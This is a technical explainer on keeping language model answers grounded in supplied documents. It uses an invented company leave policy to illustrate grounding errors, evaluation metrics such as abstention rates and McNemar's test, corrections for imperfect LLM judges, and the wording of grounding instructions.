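# Keeping a language model to its supplied text with instructions and supervised fine-tuning

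## What it means for an answer to be grounded in supplied text

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns learned in training. Many people use such models to answer questions about a particular document, such as a staff handbook, a contract or a patient's record. They put the document in the prompt with the question. The model's answer is grounded when the document supports its claims.

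Models often add material from elsewhere, even when explicitly told to use only the document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models under such instructions on documents from finance, medicine, law and other fields. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 74.2% of the prompts. A reply failed if it contained even one unsupported claim or dodged the question, so not all the failures were due to unsupported claims.

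### How a model writes an answer from a document

The text supplied with the question is the context, and the model that writes the answer is the generator. A typical prompt holds an instruction, the context and the question. From these the generator computes a probability for every token it could write next (a token is a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, write one step of this as

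$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, $c$ the context, $x$ the question with any instruction, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

The generator's parametric knowledge is what it can state from $\theta$ without $c$. This knowledge stays frozen after training, as Mishra, Niroula and colleagues note in *SoK* (2026), and that is a large part of the reason for supplying context. But every token depends on both $c$ and $\theta$. Nobody can switch off $\theta$ to get an answer based only on the document, because the same weights hold facts about the world and process the document. Shi and colleagues give an example with LLaMA, an open model from 2023. The prompt contained a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answered "Two" when asked how many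 times Argentina had won.

Often an automatic search chooses the context. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the generator. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who combined a search over Wikipedia with a generator called BART. They also found that their system could shift between relying on retrieved documents and relying on the generator's weights within a single sentence. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one document strongly influenced the start of the title, but no particular document had much influence on the rest. Given only "The Sun" and no documents, BART could still complete the title. Relying on the weights in this way does harm only when they lead to different words than the document does.

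### A leave policy as an example

Suppose an invented company, Tilbury Pumps, gives its staff a question-answering assistant whose context is this document:

> Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2026
>
> 1. Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid annual leave in the calendar year.
> 2. The payroll office approves requests for leave. Staff must send a request at least 14 days before the first day off.
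> 3. During their first 90 days, staff may take unpaid leave only.

The document contains the answer to the first question below but no information on the second. Its answer to the third differs from common practice, since a line manager approves leave in most workplaces.

| Question | Reply that keeps to the policy | Reply with an ungrounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| How much paid leave do full-time staff get? | 23 days a year. | 23 days a year, plus public holidays. |
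| Can I carry unused days into next year? | The policy has no rule on carrying days over, so I can't tell from it. | Yes, up to five days. |
| Who approves my request? | The payroll office. | Your line manager. |

A claim is grounded if the context supports it and ungrounded otherwise. The terms apply to individual claims because one answer can contain both kinds. Rule 1 supports "23 days a year", for example, but nothing in the context supports "plus public holidays". The middle reply to the carry-over question is an abstention, a reply that the available information does not settle the matter.

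An answer can be grounded in the text without quoting it. For example, if a leave policy requires longer service for paid days off, the model should answer "no" to an employee in her second month who asks for one next week, even though no sentence in the policy mentions her case. *RankJudge* (2026), which uses a language model to check claims against a reference document, accepts paraphrase and reasonable inference across several statements as grounded, and rejects extrapolation and invented detail. *GRACE* (2026) requires the passage to contain every piece of information needed to verify the answer, a test that is easy to apply by hand.

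A plausible claim is not grounded unless the supplied text supports it. "Part-time staff receive fewer days" is very likely true at Tilbury Pumps, but nothing in the policy supports it. The grading rules in *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) do not count such claims as grounded, nor claims that are much more certain than their evidence. Graders will still disagree about some inferences, so it is better to agree on a rule for these before counting anything.

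### Groundedness and truth

Whether the supplied text supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. To illustrate all four combinations of support and truth with Tilbury Pumps, suppose that the company raised the allowance to 25 days in July but nobody updated the document. Suppose also that a separate memo, which the assistant never receives, lets staff carry over five days.

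| | True at the company | False at the company |
|---|---|---|
| The policy supports it | "The payroll office approves leave." | "Full-time staff get 23 days." |
| The policy does not support it | "Staff may carry over five days." | "Line managers approve leave." |

The lower left cell causes most of the confusion, because a reader who knows the company would mark that answer correct. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient's record lists pneumonia, treated with "antibiotics", and the model's summary gives the drug as amoxicillin. The paper classes the summary as factual but unfaithful to the record. Even "factual" seems generous, because although amoxicillin is a common treatment for pneumonia, nothing shows that this patient took it.

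Researchers can use the upper right cell to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's parametric knowledge. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of false paragraphs, including one that implicitly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that answers "Paris" after reading a true paragraph about Paris might have used either source, but if it answers "Rome" after reading the false one, the answer can only have come from the context.

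A model that is good at answering from supplied documents is not necessarily good at answering factual questions without them. Cheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the first task and 30.7% on the second, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. A model's reputation for factual knowledge is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep to a supplied document such as a leave policy.

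Authors also define "grounded" differently. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) counts an answer as grounded if either the prompt or the training data supports it, so many true answers from memory would qualify. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, requires an answer to agree with the supplied documents and the cited source to be law that governs the question. Figures from papers with such different definitions are not directly comparable.

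### How ungrounded claims arise

The simplest cause of an ungrounded answer is that the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. If a leave policy has no rule on carrying days over, a model can easily make one up, because many other policies have such a rule. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose context contained enough information for a definite answer from questions whose context did not. In the second group, the models often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Adding context also made abstention rarer overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop occurred because the added documents contained answers. The models also date from 2024, and the study accepted answers that drew on parametric knowledge. Still, a document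 on the right topic seems to make a model readier to answer, whether or not the document contains the answer.

A second cause is knowledge conflict, where the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another, as with the payroll office and the line manager. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes this as a gap between the distribution of the model's answers to a question $q$ alone, $P_\theta(a \mid q)$, and the distribution of its answers given the context as well, $P_\theta(a \mid q, c)$. Studies have differed widely on whether the context or parametric knowledge prevails. Monea and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the true answer and a false one in the supplied paragraph. It chose the false answer 1% of the time with no special instruction, and 28% of the time when instructed to rely on the context.

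Newer models mostly adopt the answer in the supplied text, even when it is false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models by placing one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, largely about films and books. On the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 adopted the false answer in 94% to 99% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 72%. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to about 71% for Claude and GPT-5.5, 54% for Llama and 43% for DeepSeek, but barely changed for Gemini.

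This is a one-author preprint with one-sentence contexts, and real documents are messier. The comparison with 2023 is also loose because the two studies used different materials. But the effect of an earlier answer is large. The Tilbury assistant will probably answer "the payroll office" if the policy is in the prompt from the start. The risk that it will stick to a wrong answer is much higher if it has already told the employee to ask her line manager before the policy arrives.

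An answer can repeat a detail from the supplied text and still be ungrounded if the text is about something else. Suppose a search returns the 2023 leave policy, which allows 21 days, and the assistant tells an employee that she has 21 days this year. The context contains the number but doesn't support the claim about this year, so a checker who looks only for the number will miss the error. Names can also be ambiguous. Joren and colleagues point out that "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. In legal research the passage may come from the wrong jurisdiction, and *Hallucination-Free?* uses the term "misgrounded" for an answer that cites an inapplicable source or misinterprets the source it cites.

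The remaining errors are errors of reading, where the right passage is present but the answer departs from it. A model may turn "full-time staff receive 23 days" into "all staff receive 23 days", or treat the 14 days' notice as a limit on the length of a holiday. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers on a non-trivial share of questions whose context was sufficient. In some cases the model had failed to combine facts from different places or to do the arithmetic, but in a substantial number the researchers could not determine the cause.

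One likely contributor to ungrounded answers is that single tokens sometimes reflect what the model learned in training instead of the supplied text. Duong and colleagues imitated this by generating text mostly from a model that had the context and, at random steps, taking a token from a model that did not. The text was fluent and close to the source, but it had contradictions and additions scattered through it. This does not prove that natural errors arise in the same way, but it shows that a little interference is enough to produce similar errors.

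The two main ways to counter these problems are grounding instructions and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A grounding instruction is wording in the prompt that restricts the answer to what the context supports. SFT changes the model's weights by training it further on prompts paired with the replies it should give.

### When to restrict a model to its context

Restricting a model to the supplied text makes sense when that text has authority over the question. An employee of Tilbury Pumps who asks about a company rule wants Tilbury's own rule. Giving the usual rule at other companies is worse than giving no answer, because the employee could mistake it for Tilbury's. The same applies to questions about what a contract provides and to summaries of patient records, where a plausible drug name that isn't in the record could mislead the next doctor.

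Restricting a model to its supplied text makes less sense when the sources are unreliable. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) assumes that a retrieved passage may be correct, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant, and trains the generator to choose between the passage and its parametric knowledge. A strict restriction removes that choice, so a false web page leads to a false answer. Telling models to answer from their own knowledge instead has had mixed results. When Jeripity Venkata did this and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still adopted the false answer in 6% to 12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%.

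When the source is incomplete, restricting a model to it means losing some correct answers. The stronger models in the study by Joren and colleagues correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions whose context was insufficient. Some of those answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, but many came from parametric knowledge, and a model that kept strictly to its context would have abstained instead. That loss is serious for a general research assistant but probably acceptable for one that answers questions about the leave policy. Restriction does not fix the outdated allowance in rule 1, however, so the assistant will keep telling staff that they have 23 days until somebody corrects the document.

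## Measuring the error rate before and after a change

To test whether an instruction or a round of fine-tuning reduces ungrounded claims, a tester runs the same questions with and without the change. The tester then splits the answers into claims, judges each claim against the context, and compares the two runs question by question. The judging needs the most care because the choice of judge can greatly affect the result. The measured benefit of one method for repairing ungrounded answers ranged from 1.5 to 28.4 points depending on the judge.

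### The test set and the two runs

The test set needs some questions that the context answers, some that it doesn't, and some where the context conflicts with what the model would say without it. The unanswerable questions test whether the model has learned to decline, but a model that declines everything would get them all right, so the set needs answerable ones too.

One document can supply all three kinds of test case. The Tilbury Pumps policy answers "How much paid leave do full-time staff get?", but if the tester deletes rule 1, it no longer does. "Who approves my request?" is a mild conflict without any edit. For documents about the wider world, the tester can create a conflict by asking the model each question without any context, noting its answer, and editing the document to support a different one. Someone then has to read every edited document. If rule 1 is gone but a later clause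 mentions "the 23 days", the question is still answerable and the "unanswerable" label is wrong.

The runs before and after the change should differ only in the change being tested, so the model version, documents and settings should stay the same. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, so some replies will differ between runs even if nothing has changed. Running the unchanged version twice shows how many replies differ by chance. The tester should also develop the new instruction using questions outside the test set, since wording tuned on the test set will seem to work better on those questions than in actual use.

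### From replies to rates

Suppose the assistant writes: "Full-time staff get 23 days a year, plus public holidays, and the payroll office approves requests." This sentence makes three claims, and the policy supports the first and third. The claim-level rate is the number of unsupported claims divided by the total number of claims, here one in three. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, so this answer counts as a failure.

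Splitting by sentence is easier to automate. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a prompt that has a language model label each sentence of a reply as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. The last label covers sentences such as greetings and opinions, which should be left out of the denominator so that adding them doesn't lower the error rate. The Tilbury sentence above would get a single "unsupported" label, even though two of its claims are supported.

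Judging sentence by sentence also caught more ungrounded replies. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole reply, it passed 94% of the replies that people had marked as ungrounded. With a sentence-by-sentence prompt it passed 32%, but it wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded replies, up from 1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of ungrounded replies with a single verdict and 56% sentence by sentence. Both are 2024 models, but the size of the effect is a good reason to avoid asking any judge for a single overall verdict without checking the judge first.

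Refusals need their own measures. The attempt rate is the share of all questions that the model tries to answer. The correct-abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which it declines, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable ones on which it declines. Any of these figures can improve while the assistant gets no better:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can improve for a bad reason |
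|---|---|---|
| Claim-level rate | Unsupported claims ÷ all claims | Answers fill up with supported claims that nobody asked for |
| Response-level rate | Answers with an unsupported claim ÷ all questions, or ÷ attempts | Answers become shorter or vaguer, or the model declines more |
| Attempt rate | Attempted answers ÷ all questions | The model guesses |
| Correct-abstention rate | Refusals ÷ unanswerable questions | The model declines everything |
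| Over-abstention rate | Refusals ÷ answerable questions | The model never declines |

Length has a large effect on the response-level rate. If each claim has an independent chance $e$ of being unsupported, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. At $e = 3\%$, that is 9% for 3 claims and 31% for 12. An instruction that only makes answers shorter will therefore appear to improve grounding, even though $e$ has not changed.

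The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, models answered trivia questions without any document. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more of the full set correctly than GPT-5, about 57% against 56%. But GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and o3 only 2%, so GPT-5 was ahead by 64% to 58% on the questions each model attempted. GPT-5 mini is a more extreme case. It was right on half of its attempts, about the same as GPT-5.1, but it declined two thirds of the questions.

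### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A tester asks an assistant 1,000 questions, 700 of them answerable from the context and 300 not, and then asks them again with a grounding instruction added to the prompt.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable (700)** | | |
| Correct | 600 | 560 |
| Ungrounded | 70 | 30 |
| Declined | 30 | 110 |
| **Unanswerable (300)** | | |
| Ungrounded | 180 | 60 |
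| Declined | 120 | 240 |

After the change, ungrounded answers fall from 250 to 90, or from 25% to 9% of all questions. As a share of the questions the model attempts, they fall from 29.4% (250 of 850) to 13.8% (90 of 650). Correct abstention rises from 40% to 80%, and over-abstention rises from 4.3% (30 of 700) to 15.7% (110 of 700).

Among attempts at answerable questions alone, the ungrounded share drops from 10.4% to 5.1%, so skipping unanswerable questions doesn't fully explain the fall among all attempts. The instruction has made the model answer less often and made its answers more likely to be grounded, but 40 fewer people get a correct answer.

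The instruction removes 160 ungrounded answers and adds 80 needless refusals. If an ungrounded answer is $w$ times as harmful as a needless refusal, the change is worth making when $160w > 80$, that is, when an ungrounded answer is more than half as harmful as a needless refusal. The leave policy easily meets this condition, since an employee may book a holiday relying on a made-up rule.

That threshold depends on the mix of questions, however. Suppose only 5% of real questions are unanswerable, and the model behaves on each kind as it did in the test. The benefit shrinks, because most of it came from the unanswerable questions, and needless refusals become more common. The change is then worthwhile only if an ungrounded answer is at least about 1.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If testers report results for the two kinds of question separately, readers can recalculate the threshold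 for their own mix.

Some replies don't fit any of the three outcomes in the table. For example, a reply such as "The policy covers several kinds of leave" can be fully supported by the context but not answer the question. These replies need their own category, or they will be counted as successes.

### Testing the difference in pairs

Because both runs use the same questions, the tester can look at what happened to each one. Suppose the 1,000 questions divide as follows:

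| | Ungrounded after | Not ungrounded after |
|---|---|---|
| **Ungrounded before** | 70 | 180 |
| **Not ungrounded before** | 20 | 730 |

The 800 questions with the same result both times carry no information about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 200. If the change made no difference, a question that switched would be equally likely to switch in either direction, so about 100 should have gone each way. With $b$ questions that improved and $c$ that got worse, the test statistic is

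$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(180-20)^2}{180+20} = 128.$$

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall. The estimated fall from the same data is 16 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13.4 to 18.6.

For small tests, it is better to compute the probability exactly by treating each switch as a coin toss. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, 12 improve and 4 get worse, so the error rate falls by 8 points. In 16 fair coin tosses, a split of 12 to 4 or more uneven, in either direction, occurs about 7.7% of the time. Many informal prompt comparisons use fewer than 100 questions.

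The test assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one leave policy are not, because a model that misreads rule 2 will get several of them wrong. One remedy is to resample whole documents instead of questions when computing the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a different task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The study drew 82 papers at random with replacement, took all the pairs from those papers, recalculated the result, and repeated this 10,000 times.

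### What FACTS Grounding measures

The best-known public test of grounding is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 items. Jacovi and colleagues report that human writers built each item from a web document, a request that the document can answer, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. The writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a good score is little evidence of skill at those.

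An eligibility check catches replies that dodge the request before the judges look for unsupported claims. Without it, a model could score well by writing only "The company faced challenges in Q3". Several language models act as judges because models tend to favour their own output. In version 1, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own replies about 3 points higher on average than those of other models. A reply was ineligible only if all three judges agreed, and the check lowered scores by 1 to 5 points.

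The researchers checked by hand that every FACTS item contains an instruction to rely exclusively on the document. A FACTS score therefore measures the error that remains with a grounding instruction, not how much the instruction reduced it. But 860 of the items are public, so anyone can run them with and without the instruction. Some of the instructions also set a format, such as exactly three bullet points, so a fair comparison should remove only the grounding part. The score doesn't measure correct abstention either, because the requests are meant to be answerable.

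Version 2, from December 2025, kept the prompts but replaced the judges Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues also slightly revised the judges' prompt. They compared the old and new judges on 320 replies that people had labelled. The precision and recall they report imply that 68 of these replies were ungrounded. With the original prompt, the old judges passed between 48 and 58 of the 68. In version 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22, but GPT-5 also wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 grounded replies.

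For this reason, scores from the two versions are not comparable. The top score in the version 1 paper was 83.6%, for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. In version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%), Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%), GPT-5.1 (50.0%) and o4 mini (29.3%). Newer models did not always beat their predecessors. The four highest scores all went to models from the two companies that made the judges, and the published figures don't show how much of that is due to favouritism by the judges. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, holds the private items and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

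### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge that misses a third of the ungrounded replies doesn't make measurement hopeless, provided somebody knows its error rates. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of ungrounded replies that it flags, and $k$ its specificity, the share of the other replies that it clears. If the true rate of ungrounded replies is $\pi$, the judge will on average flag a share

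$$r = s\pi + (1-k)(1-\pi),$$

made up of correct flags and false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r + k - 1}{s + k - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it equivalently as the observed rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Some papers, including both FACTS papers, treat "grounded" as the positive result, so their false positives are ungrounded replies that the judge passed. It is therefore worth checking how a paper defines a positive before putting its numbers into the formula.

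Take the worked example again, with a judge that flags 80% of ungrounded replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Before the instruction it flags 200 of the 250 ungrounded replies and 75 of the other 750, which makes 27.5%. After the instruction it flags 72 of the 90 and 91 of the other 910, or 16.3%. The correction recovers the true rates:

$$\frac{0.275 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.25, \qquad \frac{0.163 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.09.$$

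The raw figures overstate both rates, because false alarms outnumber misses when most replies are fine. They also understate the improvement, showing 11.2 points instead of 16. If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both runs, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $s+k-1$, which is 0.7 here.

In practice $s$ and $k$ are estimates from replies that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in them can be larger than the uncertainty from the test itself. With $n$ test replies, $m_1$ labelled ungrounded replies and $m_0$ labelled replies of the other kind, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

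$$\frac{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\frac{k(1-k)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+k-1)^2}.$$

If the tester in the example has labelled 100 grounded and 100 ungrounded replies, the rate after the instruction is 9% plus or minus 8.4 points. A margin that wide makes the estimate almost useless, even with 1,000 test questions. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because false alarms occur on grounded replies, which make up 91% of the total. Labelling 180 grounded replies and 20 ungrounded ones would take the same effort and narrow the margin to 6.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. They also give an adjusted interval for small samples.

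The fall can be estimated more precisely than either rate. The false-alarm rate cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, leaving $11.2 \div 0.7 = 16$ points. With 100 labels of each kind, the uncertainty in the judge's error rates adds only about 2 points either way. This again assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both runs.

The correction formula divides by $s+k-1$, which is smaller for a weaker judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. The value of $s+k-1$ was about 0.84 for GPT-5.4 in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. For the FACTS judges, the labelled replies imply values of only 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.40 for GPT-5.

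If the two judges made errors at these rates on every model's replies, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would score about 78%, and a model that did so in every reply would score about 42%, before any deduction for ineligible replies. The top models on the leaderboard, at 74% and 76%, would then have far less room to improve than it appears. But o3 and o4 mini scored well below 42%. The eligibility check may explain some of that gap, and 68 ungrounded replies are a small sample. Most of the gap is probably due to the judges' error rates differing from model to model, in which case the same correction won't work for every model.

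### When the change also affects the judge

The same problem can arise between two versions of one assistant. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) examined it for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to fix software faults. Li compared the verdicts of three judges on 20 pairs of versions with the results of the software's own tests, which show whether a fix works. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error rates changed detectably between versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the test results could not confirm.

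Correcting the new version's results with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. This result comes from a single-author preprint about code, and the size of the effect may be quite different for grounded answers. But the mechanism could easily carry over, because a grounding instruction changes how replies read as well as what they claim. They become shorter and may quote the document or name the rule they rely on, which makes them easier to check.

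Suppose that in the worked example this halves the judge's false alarms, from 10% to 5%, on the replies written after the instruction. The judge now flags 11.75% of them. A tester who corrects this with the old false-alarm rate gets

$$\frac{0.1175 + 0.9 - 1}{0.7} = 0.025,$$

or 2.5%, when the true rate is 9%. The instruction would seem to have nearly eliminated ungrounded answers. The way to avoid this is to have people label a sample of replies from both versions, without knowing which is which, and to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

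A judge's average accuracy can mislead here as well. Li shows that the measured difference depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails, which may be harder to judge than the rest. A judge that always detects an invented carry-over rule but misses "all staff" in place of "full-time staff" will do well on average and still miss most of the effect of a change that mainly prevents misreadings.

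Once people have labelled both versions' replies to the same questions, the judge's verdicts may add little. With 80 labelled tasks, adding them narrowed Li's interval by only 5%. For a small test set, people can therefore realistically read every reply from both runs instead of using a judge.

Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a tester treats them as the truth, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity only describe how often it agrees with the labeller. If a labeller skims a long contract and overlooks a missing condition, a judge that correctly flags the problem will be marked as raising a false alarm. The paper gives a correction for this, but it requires the labellers' error rates and assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful for grounding, because both can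 miss a claim that is plausible but absent from the document.

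## Telling the model to use only the supplied text

A grounding instruction is the easiest change to test, because it needs no training and takes minutes to write. Most grounding instructions have several parts: the name of the source, a ban on outside knowledge, a rule for settling disagreements and a request for quotations. Each part should affect a different kind of error.

### Three versions of the instruction

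Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *How faithful are RAG models?*, compared a loose, a standard and a strict instruction on GPT-4. (They called a later version of the paper *ClashEval*.) For the Tilbury Pumps assistant, a loose instruction could read:

> Here is the Tilbury Pumps leave policy. Take it into account, but use your own judgment and your knowledge of how leave usually works.

A standard one could read:

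> Use the Tilbury Pumps leave policy below to answer the question.

And a strict one:

> 1. Your only source for company rules is the document headed "Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2026". Employees may supply facts about themselves in their messages. Your earlier replies are not a source.
> 2. Do not add facts about leave from general knowledge, even if they are probably true. You may use ordinary reasoning and arithmetic to apply a rule.
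> 3. If the policy differs from common practice, give the policy's answer. If two passages in the policy conflict, report both.
> 4. First copy the sentences that settle the question, with their rule numbers. Then answer from them.
> 5. If the policy does not settle the question, say so.

The three versions differ in which ungrounded replies they permit:

| Reply | Loose | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
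| "23 days a year, plus public holidays." | Allowed | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Yes, you can carry over up to five days." | Allowed | Not clearly forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Your line manager approves requests." | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A model that adds public holidays under the standard wording has arguably not broken its instructions, because the wording doesn't exclude them. It is worth checking that the instructions ruled out an error before blaming the model for ignoring them.

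### What each clause should change

The clause that names the source matters because the prompt contains the employee's messages and the assistant's earlier replies as well as the policy. Jeripity Venkata's experiments showed that an earlier reply can strongly influence the model. Naming the document by title and year should weaken that influence and also help when a search returns the 2023 policy by mistake.

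An instruction to use only the supplied text needs an exception for some facts in employees' messages. For example, an employee might write, "I've used 5 days and my manager says I get 25. How many are left?" The assistant should take the 5 days used from her message but the allowance from the policy. If the policy gives her 23 days, the answer is 18.

The ban on outside knowledge should remove additions such as public holidays and invented carry-over rules. If the ban is too broad, it may also remove valid inferences. An employee in her second month who asks for a paid day off next week should get the answer "no", but the model has to recognize that two months is less than 90 days. The strict version therefore bans outside facts about leave but permits reasoning. A test set should include a few such questions, because a model that starts refusing to answer them has probably taken the ban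 too literally.

The clause on disagreement applies only when the supplied text conflicts with the model's general knowledge, so it should affect "Who approves my request?" and have little effect on the other questions. Conflicts between documents need a separate rule, such as an instruction to use the policy for the current year. If the search returns both the 2023 policy with 21 days and the 2026 policy with 23, an instruction to prefer the policy over general knowledge doesn't determine which one the model should use.

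Asking the model to quote the relevant text before it answers should reduce misreadings, such as "all staff" for "full-time staff", because each token depends on the output so far. Once the model has copied "The payroll office approves requests for leave", those words directly precede its answer. A citation that the model adds after its answer cannot have this effect. A program can also check that the quoted sentence is in the document, although a genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it.

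The prompts in *Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing whether models stay within a knowledge base, allow at most one citation per answer. This limit makes answers easy to trace and stops the model from combining sources that may conflict. But some correct answers need two rules. For example, it takes both rules 2 and 3 to show that an employee who sends a request on her 80th day can take paid leave from her 94th.

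The last clause, on declining, has the most evidence behind it and the next section covers it.

### How GPT-4 responded to strict and loose wording

Wu and colleagues tested prompt wording by giving a model documents altered to contradict its own answers. They prepared 1,294 questions on six subjects: drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and cities from Wikipedia. They asked GPT-4 Turbo each question without a document, then gradually changed the answer in the document and asked again with each altered version.

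For drug doses, records and news, the altered values were the correct number multiplied by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10. Altered years were off by up to a century in either direction. Names and cities had three degrees of change, so Miami became Fort Lauderdale at the first degree, an invented city called Marisole at the second, and Miameme at the third.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4 answered 20 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the original document, which stated that dose, and 45 mg when the document was altered to say 45 mg. When the altered document said 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4 answered 20 mg again. Across all six subjects, GPT-4 gave the document's altered answer less often the further that answer was from the one it gave without a document.

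The researchers measured the model's confidence in its own answer from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote without a document. With $x$ as the question and $n$ tokens in the answer, the measure is

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. The measure is imperfect because it also depends on wording. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one fact but splits it among several phrasings, the score will be lower than if there were only one way to write the fact.

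When GPT-4's confidence was higher, it adopted the document's answer less often. On average, adoption fell 2.3 points for each 10-point rise in confidence. It fell only 1 point for news, where GPT-4 rarely had a good answer of its own, and 4.5 points for Wikipedia dates. The much smaller Mistral-7B was far more sensitive, with adoption falling about 8 points for both dates and drug doses.

The standard instruction told GPT-4 to use the retrieved context to answer the question. The strict one told it to adhere absolutely to the context and not to rely on previous knowledge. The loose one told it to consider the context but to use "reasonable judgment based on what you know" about the subject. GPT-4 adopted the context's answer more often under the strict instruction than under the standard one at every level of confidence. It did so much less often under the loose instruction, and the rate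 dropped more steeply as confidence rose.

Wu and colleagues ran this comparison only on GPT-4 and present it as curves, without percentages. The strict instruction differs from the standard one in two ways, so we cannot tell whether the demand for adherence or the ban on previous knowledge caused the effect. In the later version of the study, models of the same period differed considerably. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 58% of the time and Claude Opus 29%.

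### Why the effect depends on the model's confidence

A small calculation shows how the same instruction can have a large effect on one question and almost none on another. Suppose a model gives either the document's answer or its own, and the log-odds of giving the document's are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{document's answer})}{P(\text{own answer})} = 4 - 4p + g,$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence in its own answer and $g$ is the push from the instruction. Let $g$ be $+1$ for a strict instruction and $-1$ for a loose one. All these numbers are invented, but the resulting pattern resembles GPT-4's:

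| Confidence in own answer | Document's answer, loose | Document's answer, strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 99% | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 35% | 80% | 45 points |

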